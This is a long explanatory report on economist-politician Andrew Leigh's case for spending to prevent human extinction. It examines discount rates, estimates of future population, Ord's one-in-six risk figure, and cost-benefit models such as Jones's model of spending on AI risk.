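# Andrew Leigh on valuing future generations and the economics of existential risk

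## Who Andrew Leigh is and what he says is at stake

Andrew Leigh (born 1972) is an Australian economist and Labor politician who argues that governments do far too little to prevent human extinction. He has a doctorate in public policy from Harvard and was a professor of economics at the Australian National University before entering parliament in 2010. He represents the seat of Fenner, and the University of Tasmania's event notice *The Economics of Human Extinction* (2026) gives his current title as Assistant Minister for Productivity, Competition, Charities and Treasury. Extinction is something of a sideline for him, as the books listed in his SXSW Sydney festival biography, *Andrew Leigh*, are mostly about inequality, community life and the use of randomised trials in policy.

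Leigh argues that extinction would kill everyone now living and prevent every life that might have followed, that those later lives matter as much as ours, and that the chance of extinction this century is far from negligible. He says markets and governments nonetheless have weak reasons to pay for prevention. Most steps in his argument rest on other people's work, above all that of Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who surveys the threats to humanity and estimates the probability of each in *The Precipice* (2020).

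In this report, extinction risk means the chance that the human species dies out. Existential risk includes extinction as well as outcomes that permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Leigh often switches between the two without saying so.

### How he came to the subject

Leigh grew up fearing nuclear war. He told the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast *Mindscape* in 2022 that, at about the age of ten, he and a schoolmate agreed they would never finish high school because the world would end first. As a teenager he joined anti-nuclear rallies. But in *What's the worst that could happen?*, an article for the Lowy Institute, he writes that when he entered parliament, his priority was people's quality of life and existential risk was not prominent in his thinking. He cared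 about climate change but gave no thought to runaway artificial intelligence. He credits the change in his thinking to considering probabilities, and in particular to Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of catastrophe within a century.

The book that followed, *What's the Worst That Could Happen? Existential Risk and Extreme Politics* (2021), covers the main dangers and adds Leigh's own claim that populism makes all of them worse. By populism he means politics framed as a fight between a pure people and a vile elite. He argues that populist leaders distrust experts, damage institutions and withdraw from international agreements, which weakens the defences against every threat.

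The *Mindscape* interview adds little to Leigh's argument, but Carroll kept asking where the numbers came from, and Leigh was more open about how uncertain they were than he was in his lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He gave the lecture in Hobart on 21 May, and the Australian Treasury published it. In it, he adapts his argument for economists, leaving out populism and relying instead on a welfare formula, an account of why markets underprovide safety, and recent papers on economic growth and catastrophe.

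### Disaster and extinction

Economists have long studied depressions, wars and pandemics, and in all of these people eventually rebuild. After extinction nobody does. Leigh expresses the difference with a standard formula for a society's welfare over time:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

- c_t is consumption at time t, and u(c_t) is the wellbeing that people get from it.
- S_t is a switch. It equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 from extinction onwards.
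- e^(−ρt) shrinks wellbeing the later it comes, at a yearly rate ρ (rho). Whether future lives deserve any such markdown is a dispute of its own.
- ∫ adds up the results over all future time, and E averages over the ways the future might go, weighting each by its probability. The total is W.

Suppose a depression cuts wellbeing by a tenth for ten years. Leaving ρ aside, society loses the equivalent of one normal year, and then c recovers. If S goes to 0, society loses every year still to come. Under the formula, raising the chance of surviving this century by one percentage point is therefore worth one per cent of everything that would come after it. Leigh illustrates the same idea with a picture borrowed from Ord, in which the value of humanity's existence is a curve over time. A disaster dents the curve, while extinction erases everything to the right.

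Leigh concedes that nobody can specify the probabilities properly, but he wants to keep cost-benefit analysis as a disciplined way to reckon with the size of the loss. *Weakness of economics of extinction*, a Canberra Times column by Hull (2026), goes further and takes the lecture to mean that cost-benefit analysis cannot handle the problem, because the cost of extinction is in theory infinite and so is the price worth paying to avoid it. But the formula gives a finite sum as long as ρ is above zero and wellbeing grows at a steady rate lower than ρ. The sum is finite even at ρ = 0 if humanity has to end some day anyway.

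The switch, S, is more of a problem because it stays at 1 under a permanent tyranny, or after a collapse that leaves a few million people farming forever. Those outcomes hold down u(c) instead. Leigh accepts in the lecture that a catastrophe that rules out recovery could belong in the same category as extinction, but in his formula it is a different event, and a smaller loss as long as the remaining lives are worth living. The difference matters because the probability he puts into the formula covers both, not extinction alone.

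The formula also has no term for the number of people alive. If u is the wellbeing of an average person, a world of ten billion scores no better than a world of ten thousand. The formula can reflect the vast numbers of future people in Leigh's speeches only if u is everybody's wellbeing added together.

### How many people might follow

In his Lowy Institute article, Leigh counts about 10,000 human generations so far and another 30 million to come if humanity lasts the billion years or so before the Sun engulfs the Earth. That would make humanity's future some 3,000 times as long as its past. In the lecture, he says that roughly 100 billion people have lived and that the number yet to come could reach "into the trillions". He also cites an estimate of a billion billion future people for every person who has ever lived.

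These figures differ by about seventeen orders of magnitude. A billion billion for each of 100 billion people is 10²⁹, while a trillion is 10¹². The smaller figure also does not fit Leigh's own timescale, because a few trillion people over a billion years is only a few hundred thousand per century, about the present population of Canberra.

The larger figure comes from Newberry (2021), *How many lives does the future hold?*, a technical report for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute that he calls a working draft. He first assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. The fossil record suggests that mammal species last one to ten million years, so he takes one million as a cautious lifespan for humanity. He multiplies this by 11 billion lives per century (the United Nations projection of population in 2100, held constant) and gets about 100 trillion lives. Any higher estimate depends on people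 settling space, or on digital persons, meaning minds that run on computers and count morally as people do.

| Estimate | Future lives |
|---|---|
| Leigh's "trillions" | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Newberry, Earth only, one million years | 10¹⁴ |
| Leigh's 30 million generations, at 11 billion lives per century | 10¹⁷ |
| Newberry, for a reader sceptical of space settlement | 10²⁸ |
| A billion billion for each person who has lived | 10²⁹ |
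| Newberry, main estimate | 10³⁰ |
| Newberry, all reachable galaxies settled, with digital persons | 10⁵⁴ |

Newberry's totals are expected values, or averages over possible futures, so a small chance of an enormous outcome can dominate them. Giving the last row even a one-in-a-trillion chance would raise the average to 10⁴². The main estimate therefore depends heavily on which scenarios are included. The sceptic's figure is also higher than its inputs suggest. This imaginary reader gives a 1 in 10,000 chance to settling the Solar System and none to going further, and multiplying the inputs Newberry lists gives about 10²³. The published figure comes from a simulation, and perhaps a few huge draws pulled up its average.

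Leigh's case doesn't need those assumptions. One hundred trillion lives is already a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived, and that figure doesn't assume space travel. He makes his case look more speculative than necessary by quoting the billion billion without its assumptions. The two figures also give very different answers when multiplied by a tiny cut in risk.

All of these counts leave out animals. Leigh notes in the lecture that there may be between 1,000 and 100,000 sentient vertebrates for every human. He cites an argument by O'Brien (2025) that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish, so total animal welfare on Earth may already be negative. On that view, human survival would matter for animals mainly because later humans might relieve their suffering. Leigh reports the argument but does not include it in his formula.

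### The one-in-six estimate

Ord personally judges the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next hundred years to be one in six. He already assumes that humanity will make serious efforts to protect itself. Leigh told Carroll that a 90-year-old has about the same chance of dying within a year.

He also likes to compare the risk to playing Russian roulette once a century. Ten rounds leave a survival chance of (5/6)¹⁰, or 16 per cent, which matches his statement that humanity would have a five-in-six chance of not reaching the year 3000. But that risk is hard to reconcile with a future of 30 million generations. At a steady one in six per century, humanity would last about six more centuries on average, and its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about one in 80 million. The vast future is only worth counting if the danger falls fairly soon. Newberry relies on that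 possibility, arguing that high risk can take away at most the million years he started with, while lasting safety could add hundreds of millions. The point is sound as far as it goes, since a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years is worth ten million years on average. But it makes the size of the stakes depend on the hope that later centuries will be safer, as well as on what people do in this one.

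Ord's one in six is a rough estimate. He warns readers of *The Precipice* not to treat his numbers as completely objective, and says the estimate for each danger could easily be three times too high or too low. The same margin applied to the total would give a range of about 6 to 50 per cent. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), the forum writer MichaelA found even a factor of three surprisingly confident, because errors of orders of magnitude seem possible on this subject. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed about five years of changes in the risks and said that none of his four main estimates had "moved that far".

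A speech Leigh gave in Melbourne prompted the data scientist Steven Stern to ask, in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), what such a probability can mean. Anyone can check a forecaster's one-in-six chance of rain by counting how often it rains on such days, but no one can check an extinction estimate this way. Stern grants that Ord's numbers may still be useful for ranking dangers, but he sees no reason to trust their absolute values, and he suspects that "1 in 6" is effective in public debate because it sounds alarming but not absurd. For asteroids, which have left some record, a calculation from craters on the Moon puts the chance of an extinction-level impact this century at about 1 in 300 million, against Ord's one in a million. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes the same criticism further for artificial intelligence.

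Leigh concedes much of this. When Carroll pressed him, he called the figures "heavily back of the envelope", with huge margins of error, and said he was aiming only for a rough order of magnitude. In the lecture he adds that deep uncertainty about a terminal loss is a reason for more prevention, since nobody could learn from the mistake. That is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't support an estimate of one in six over one in sixty.

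He is less careful about what the number covers. Ord's total is for existential catastrophe, and Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reported it that way when the book appeared. Leigh opens the lecture by defining extinction as the complete loss of the species, then immediately gives one in six as the chance of "such a catastrophe". Later in the lecture he describes it correctly, as a 17 per cent chance of existential catastrophe. That morning, in an interview with Ryk Goddard on ABC Radio's Hobart Breakfast (2026), he had also presented it as the chance of human extinction. Ord counts other outcomes besides extinction, so his estimate for extinction alone must be lower, though we can't tell from the total how much lower.

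Leigh, citing Newberry, says that surveys of experts produce similar figures. One survey does, with participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk giving a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction before 2100, but people who attend such a conference are hardly a neutral sample. Leigh leaves out another figure Newberry reports, a median of 1 per cent from more than 700 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus. With a hundred trillion lives at stake, a 1 per cent risk would still be alarming, but the expected loss would be about a seventeenth of what Leigh told his audience.

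The book makes the risk concrete by comparing it with road deaths. According to *What's the worst that could happen?*, a summary from the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia, a typical Australian is "fifteen times more likely" to die in a species-ending catastrophe than in a car crash. A one-in-six risk per century is about one in 600 per year if spread evenly, and a fifteenth of that is one in 9,000, which looks like the American rate of road deaths. Australian roads are much safer, so on Leigh's premises the ratio should be higher.

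One reviewer of the book objected that Leigh compares dangers measured over a century with the reader's chance of dying from ordinary causes in the next year. The fifteenfold figure seems to avoid the simplest form of that mistake, since the ratio would be near 1,500 if the century's risk had not been converted to a yearly one. But dividing by a hundred assumes that the danger is the same every year, and the reviewer's main point is that it is not. The risk from artificial intelligence next year is probably far below a hundredth of the century's total and likely to rise. The reviewer prefers a comparison with a lifetime of driving, but this gives about the same ratio and still doesn't account for when the danger arrives. A retired Australian may die of something else before most of it does, and younger Australians would survive some of the catastrophes included in Ord's one in six.

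## Whether future lives should be discounted

Governments and economists discount benefits that arrive later. At a discount rate of r a year, $1 million due in t years counts as $1 million ÷ (1 + r)^t today, so at 5 per cent a benefit a century away counts for less than a hundredth of its face value. Leigh thinks discounting is reasonable for money but wrong for lives. The distinction matters because, at ordinary rates, events more than a few generations away have little weight in a decision made today.

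### Why economists discount

Economists usually split the rate into two parts, in a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

- δ (delta) is pure time preference, the markdown on wellbeing only because it comes later.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
- η (eta) measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, doubling someone's income halves the good that an extra dollar does them.

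The ηg term adjusts the value of a future dollar for how rich people will be, not for whose lives matter. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, people will be twice as rich in 35 years, and with η at 1 an extra dollar will do them half as much good as it does us. That alone justifies a discount rate of 2 per cent. If people were getting poorer, the same term would give a future dollar more weight than a present one.

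HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British guidance for appraising public projects, sets the discount rate, r, at 3.5 per cent. This consists of 0.5 percentage points for pure time preference, 2 for society growing richer and 1 for catastrophic risk, meaning disruptions that an ordinary appraisal leaves out.

Leigh's welfare formula also has a discount rate, ρ, but it applies to wellbeing rather than dollars. The formula already counts rising incomes in u(c) and extinction in the switch S, so only δ belongs in ρ. If wellbeing is steady and humanity never ends, the whole future is worth 1/δ present years, which is 20 years at 5 per cent, 200 years at 0.5 per cent and 1,000 years at 0.1 per cent. At HM Treasury's δ of 0.5 per cent, a million years of steady wellbeing would be worth only about 200 present years.

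### Columbus and the eight billion

In the Australian Treasury's text of his Hobart lecture, Leigh accepts discount rates of 3 to 5 per cent for comparing streams of income or consumption. He says that discounting lives at 5 per cent would make Christopher Columbus count for more than all 8 billion people alive today, and one person today count for more than 8 billion people living 500 years from now. He expects most people to reject both conclusions.

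At a discount rate of 5 per cent, one life outweighs about 39 billion lives 500 years later. At 3 per cent, it outweighs only about 2.6 million. Outweighing 8 billion lives over 500 years takes a rate of nearly 4.7 per cent, so the example works only at the top of the range Leigh gives. Lower rates lead to the same result over longer periods. One life outweighs 8 billion after about 770 years at 3 per cent, and after about 4,600 years at 0.5 per cent.

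A defender of discounting would reply that governments discount consumption, not people. HM Treasury tells officials not to discount backwards at all, which answers the comparison with Columbus but not the one with 8 billion people in 500 years. The growth term does not belong in a comparison of lives, because being rich does not make a year of life worth less to someone. Without that term, and with δ at 0.5 per cent, one life today outweighs about 12 lives in 500 years. That is still hard to defend, but it is far below 39 billion, because most of the discounting in Leigh's example comes from the growth term, which he does not dispute.

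The reply isn't quite true of actual governments. HM Treasury has officials discount effects on life and health at 1.5 per cent, a rate that drops the growth term but keeps both pure time preference and catastrophic risk. At a constant 1.5 per cent, one life today counts as much as about 1,700 lives in 500 years. Australian officials convert benefits into dollars and discount them all at one rate, so a life saved later is discounted as heavily as any other benefit, unless the analyst assumes that the dollar value of a life will rise.

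### The rates governments use

The Australian government's discount rate is well above the ones Leigh criticises. The Office of Impact Analysis (2023), which assesses how well new policies are justified, requires a rate of 7 per cent a year after inflation, with further tests at 3 and 10 per cent. It has labelled this guidance "under review". The Australian Centre for Evaluation, part of Leigh's own department, repeats the requirement in the Australian Treasury's *Cost-Benefit Analysis (CBA)* (2025). At 7 per cent, $1 million in 100 years is worth about $1,150 today.

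The Office of Impact Analysis defends discounting partly by arguing that money tied up in a policy could have earned a return elsewhere. This makes sense for a toll road, where the government could invest the money instead and leave people better off. It makes less sense for extinction, because no return on investment can compensate people who no longer exist. Two of the office's other rules further reduce the estimated benefit of preventing extinction. Analysts should normally count only people living in Australia, roughly one in 300 of those at risk, and should be cautious about looking more than 20 years ahead.

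Interest rates don't explain the 7 per cent figure either. The Grattan Institute (2018) found that Australian governments had used it since at least 1989, while the real return on safe government bonds fell from 6.8 per cent to 0.8 per cent by 2017. New South Wales has cut its central rate to 5 per cent, according to the Economic Society of Australia's *New developments in NSW CBA guidelines*.

Britain lowers its discount rate for distant years, from 3.5 per cent to 3 per cent after year 30 and 2.5 per cent after year 75, because nobody knows what the right rate will be that far ahead. This uncertainty pulls the rate down. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 per cent. Then $1 million in 100 years is worth either about $370,000 or about $1,150 today, and the average, $185,000, is what a constant rate of 1.7 per cent would give. That rate is close to 1 per cent because the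 7 per cent case adds very little to the average.

For projects lasting more than 50 years, HM Treasury asks for a second calculation with δ set to zero. The Treasury takes this from the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which held that pure time preference is not ethically defensible when a policy makes large and irreversible transfers from the future to the present. Leigh's position is similar.

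The British rules may change. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report commissioned by HM Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend a discount rate of 3 per cent, falling in later years. They would use 1.5 per cent for what they call social insurance, such as pandemic preparedness, which is most valuable when society is in the worst trouble. They would keep δ at 0.5 per cent and drop the second calculation, asking officials to publish undiscounted results so that people can argue about fairness separately. HM Treasury can accept or reject these recommendations.

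| Rule | Yearly rate over the century | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Australian government | 7% | $1,150 |
| New South Wales | 5% | $7,600 |
| HM Treasury, standard | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | $51,000 |
| HM Treasury, with δ at zero | 3%, falling to 2.14% | $77,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, standard | 3%, falling to 2.25% | $78,000 |
| HM Treasury, life and health | 1.5%, falling to 1.07% | $276,000 |
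| Freeman and Groom, social insurance | 1.5%, falling to 0.75% | $339,000 |

The highest figure is nearly 300 times the lowest, a large enough difference to decide whether a government builds a pandemic laboratory. But none of these rules works for a million-year future. With δ at zero, HM Treasury's rate eventually falls to 0.86 per cent, yet a constant yearly dollar benefit that starts in year 301 and continues forever is still worth less than half of one year's benefit today. Freeman and Groom offer no rate beyond 125 years and want analysts to work out the effects on welfare directly.

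### Uncertainty and "presentism"

Carroll raised a different worry in his conversation with Leigh. We know so little about the future, he said, that a problem we leave behind might be easy to fix ten years later. Leigh agreed that this could change what we should do now, but he denied that it makes future people less valuable.

Leigh is right to separate uncertainty about future inventions from discounting. If there is an even chance that a later invention will make a precaution unnecessary, its expected benefit halves once, whereas a discount rate of 5 per cent halves it every 14 years indefinitely, regardless of what anyone invents. However, uncertainty about whether anyone will still be alive to benefit does build up each year.

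Leigh also told Carroll that valuing ourselves above later generations is a prejudice on a par with racism and sexism. The philosopher William MacAskill calls it "presentism", a term Leigh has adopted. This is a serious objection to δ, but not to discounting because later people will be richer or may never exist. Defenders of a positive δ have little evidence. HM Treasury gives a plausible range of 0 to 1 per cent, and Freeman and Groom, who settle on 0.5 per cent, admit that good estimates of society's preferences are scarce. Better estimates would not settle the matter, because a preference can be prejudiced even if most people share it.

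Carroll wanted a reason to protect the future that did not rest on adding up wellbeing. Leigh suggested love of one's descendants, from children to great-great-grandchildren and beyond. This may move people more than the Columbus example, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge of presentism, because family ties weaken with distance. Somebody who cares about the future because of those ties has reason to care more about grandchildren than about strangers in the year 2500.

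### People who might never exist

Even with a discount rate of zero, the claim that extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive depends on whether it is a loss when someone who would have had a good life is never born. Leigh takes the two main answers from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, so additional happy lives are a gain. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, and nobody is worse off for never having been born.

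Under a strict person-affecting view, the loss from extinction is the 8 billion or so people it would kill. The total view also includes everyone who would have lived afterwards, which makes the loss more than 12,000 times as large on Newberry's cautious estimate of 100 trillion future lives.

Leigh leans to the total view. In the lecture he says it is hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value. He points out that citizens talk of being good ancestors, that parents dream about their great-great-grandchildren's lives, that artists imagine others building on their work, and that the idea of progress assumes humanity will continue. But a person-affecting view can account for most of this. If people alive now want successors, extinction harms them by frustrating that hope. Wanting to leave a better world is mostly wanting whoever lives in it to live well, and has little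 bearing on how many people there should be.

Even if additional lives have some value, it doesn't follow that 100 trillion of them have 100 trillion times the value of one. Leigh acknowledges that the total view has difficulties, as Parfit stressed. The best known is its implication that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Someone who gives extra lives some weight, but less than the total view does, can agree with everything Leigh says about ancestors and artists and still reject his numbers.

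The total view also needs a theory of how population changes after a disaster before it can single out extinction. Parfit argued that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people is far smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everybody, because the survivors could rebuild. Leigh assumes a similar recovery when he describes an ordinary disaster as a dent. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden (2025) accept the total view and a zero discount rate, then ask whether the population would recover.

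They use three standard models of how many children people have:

- If social norms fix family size, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves the population half as large as it would otherwise have been, permanently.
- If natural resources limit the population, survivors have more land and food each, have more children, and fill the gap. But in this model anything that permanently expands the supply of resources also permanently raises the population, so saving lives is no longer the only way to get a larger future.
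- If parents weigh children against income, scarce labour raises wages and makes time spent on children more costly. In the authors' calibration, a disaster that kills about 35 per cent of people eventually leaves the population more than 80 per cent below its normal path.

Alexandrie and Eden offer that last figure only to show that such an outcome is possible. A simpler case, which needs no calibration, is a nuclear war that destroys half the people and half the capital. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages stay the same, and on standard assumptions so does the number of children per family. Humanity then permanently loses half of its future population, and preventing the war is worth half as much as preventing extinction. Of the three models, only the one with limited resources clearly produces the recovery Parfit had in mind, and it fits modern societies poorly, since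 births have fallen as incomes have risen. Disasters short of extinction may therefore be much worse than Leigh's picture of a dent suggests, though this doesn't make extinction any less bad.

### If the danger never passes

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) argues that a high risk of extinction can make prevention less valuable, though it seems to do the opposite. He grants the total view for the sake of argument.

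Suppose each century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same chance of extinction, r. The chance of completing the first century is 1 − r, the chance of completing two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected value of the future:

V = v(1 − r)/r

With r at one in six, V is five centuries. (The average lifetime at that risk is six centuries, but Thorstad counts only the centuries that humanity completes.) If this century's risk fell to zero and later risks stayed the same, humanity would be certain to complete this century and could then expect five more. The total would be six, a gain of exactly one century. Halving this century's risk gains half a century, whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1.

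At Newberry's rate, a century adds about 11 billion lives. But if 100 trillion people would live provided humanity survived a one-in-six extinction risk, removing that risk would add nearly 17 trillion lives in expectation. Leigh's five-in-six chance of extinction within a millennium assumes that the risk stays at one in six per century. On that assumption, the expected number of future people is only about 55 billion, fewer than have already lived.

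Thorstad tries several ways to save the larger figure. Assuming that each century is worth more than the last helps a little. Removing this century's one-in-six risk then gains six times the value of the present century if value grows linearly, and 66 times if it grows with the square of time. The gain would be about 1,100 times if value grew with the cube of time, as it could if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed, but Thorstad doubts that such expansion would start soon enough. Cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth doesn't help much either, since it would be worth two-thirds of the present century's value.

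Reducing risk now gains much more if the danger eventually ends, an idea that Thorstad calls the time of perils and traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century, low enough to give humanity about a million years. If it falls after this century, removing this century's one-in-six risk gains nearly 1,700 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the gain drops to about 320, and if it lasts fifty, to barely more than one, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

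So the stakes are astronomical only if the risk falls a long way, and soon. Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting this are weak. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but he doesn't explain how wisdom would cut the risk so much or so quickly. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but the technology that makes them rich can also bring new dangers. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, which Ord estimates pose about a 1 in 10,000 risk this century. It would do much less against a hostile superintelligence. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI itself brings lasting safety, which is a large omission.

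However, Leigh does not need to be sure that the danger will end. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this century, and it otherwise stays at one in six, then removing this century's risk is worth about 170 centuries on average. Thorstad's low figure holds only for someone who is almost certain that the danger will last. But Leigh would have to argue for the one-in-ten chance, and the lecture is mostly about why the risks are rising.

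### The paradox of doom

Thorstad's calculation has the same effect as a discount rate. An existential risk of one in six per century is equivalent to about 0.18 per cent a year, and someone who gives future lives full weight should still discount plans for them at that rate, because those people may never exist.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines how the risk of extinction affects people's willingness to wait. In its model, everybody faces a constant yearly chance of dying, m, and humanity faces a constant yearly chance of extinction, M. A selfish person discounts the future at a rate of roughly m + M, because either event would kill them. A person who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can ignore m if births replace deaths, because someone in the family will still be there to benefit. Having more children doesn't protect against extinction, so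 the discount rate for a family or society of constant size is M.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the more seriously people take extinction, the more impatient they become and the less they want to invest in preventing it. They suggest this helps explain why societies spend so little on prevention.

The logic is sound, but the effect looks small. Using an M of 0.18 per cent rather than zero reduces the value of a benefit 100 years away by about a sixth. Models of whole economies typically use a discount rate of around 5 per cent, and Growiec and Prettner cite a survey of experiments in which the average person's rate was about 33 per cent. Adding 0.18 percentage points to either rate would make little difference. It matters mainly to someone like Leigh, who starts from a rate of zero, because it reduces the value of an endless future to that of about 550 undiscounted years.

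Extinction risk is also unusual among disaster risks because it raises the discount rate. Money saved for the future is worth nothing if nobody survives to use it. Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point from their discount rate to account for rare economic disasters, because money set aside is worth more to people whom a disaster has left poor.

The model treats M as fixed, so nobody in it can spend money to reduce the danger. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to their paradox, for people who believe a measure will work. These people can support the measure and lower their estimate of M at the same time. The exception covers most of what Leigh wants governments to do. A new railway is worth less if humanity may not survive to use it, but a measure that makes extinction less likely raises the value of every other long-term investment.

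## What cutting the risk is worth and why too little is spent

Leigh also argues that large spending on prevention is justified even if unborn people count for nothing, because extinction would kill everyone now alive. If he is right, governments can act without first settling how to discount future lives or whether it is bad that someone is never born.

### Pricing a small risk of death

The argument uses the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death this year. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure reflects what people will pay to reduce risk, not what any particular person is worth. Economists estimate it with surveys, or from what people pay for smoke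 alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

Leigh's main source is the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who applies this method to artificial intelligence in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which Jones puts at $85,000. Spread over two decades, the $100,000 comes to nearly 6 per cent of GDP a year. In Australia, the Office of Impact Analysis' *Value of statistical life* (2026) recommends a lower figure of A$5.9 million, which makes avoiding the same risk worth A$59,000 a person, or roughly 3 per cent of GDP a year.

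These sums are the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk. How much a government should spend depends on how much risk the money removes.

Jones also compares existential risk with COVID-19, and Leigh repeats the comparison in his lecture. Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in the face of a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those at risk. Jones says there is little sense that 4 per cent was the right amount. Much of the loss came from people staying at home to protect themselves, whereas someone who pays to prevent extinction gets almost none of the benefit personally. The pandemic is therefore weak evidence of what people would pay to prevent extinction.

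### Jones's model

In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of that time AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and the danger is over. In slightly simplified notation, the risk that remains is:

R = R₀ [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^X]

- R₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, which Jones sets at 1 per cent.
- φ (phi) is the share of the risk that money can remove, set at half.
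- ξ (xi) is the fraction of that share that a full year's GDP would remove, also set at half.
- X is total spending, measured in years of GDP.

Spending a year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. Jones calculates that, with these values, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. If people also care about one future generation the size of the present one, the figure rises to 29.5 per cent.

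Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including starting risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of them and zero in 33 per cent, and it averaged 8.1 per cent. Leigh gives "above 8 per cent" as the result of Jones's baseline, but it is the average of the simulations. The best level drops to zero if the starting risk is only 0.1 per cent, or if money is a fifth as effective as Jones assumes.

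However, these results don't fit the value Jones puts on reducing risk. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth about $33,000. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model counts spending over ten years, but Jones measures the value of life in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of life tenfold relative to spending. With the mismatch corrected, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Most of the simulations would probably give zero as well.

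Large spending still makes sense in the corrected model if the danger is greater. The starting risk has to exceed about 2.4 per cent for any spending to be worthwhile. The best level of spending is 8.3 per cent of GDP when the risk is 5 per cent, and 15.8 per cent when it is 10 per cent. Ord estimates the risk from AI at 10 per cent, but over a century, while Jones's danger arrives within a decade. Leigh's claim that "even a modest probability" of catastrophe justifies very large sums does not hold under Jones's assumptions about what money can achieve.

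### How much safety a dollar buys

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a more favourable result with a smaller budget. They propose a package for the United States that includes prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.

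Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive.

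Shulman and Thornley's case depends heavily on their assumption that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's model, $400 billion would cut it by only about 0.005 points, roughly a twentieth as much. Shulman and Thornley argue that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of the ways the next decade might go, which they call a low bar. They may be right, since a government can buy the cheapest and best precautions first, while Jones is describing trillions of dollars of spending. But their figure is a judgement, and the package would fail their most cautious test if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

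The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the probability of extinction. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, cutting the chance to 0.8 per cent is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

Leigh takes his evidence on pandemics from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). They estimate that $250 billion would keep the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum standards for a century, and assume that this would reduce the risk of extinction from biological weapons by one-hundredth. They calculate the cost of saving a year of life using three estimates of the risk.

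| Basis of the risk estimate | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per year of life, all future people counted | Cost per year of life, discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

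In rich countries, health spending is usually considered reasonable value if it costs less than $100,000 per year of healthy life. Leigh says the case for biosecurity "remains substantial even after steep discounting", but this is true only of the estimate in the first row. On the other two estimates, Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that ordinary healthcare is better value. They also think those two are conservative, because past attacks are a poor guide to what biotechnology will make possible. The survey allows for new technology, but only through the guesses of people at the 2008 Oxford conference.

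### Why not count everyone who might ever live?

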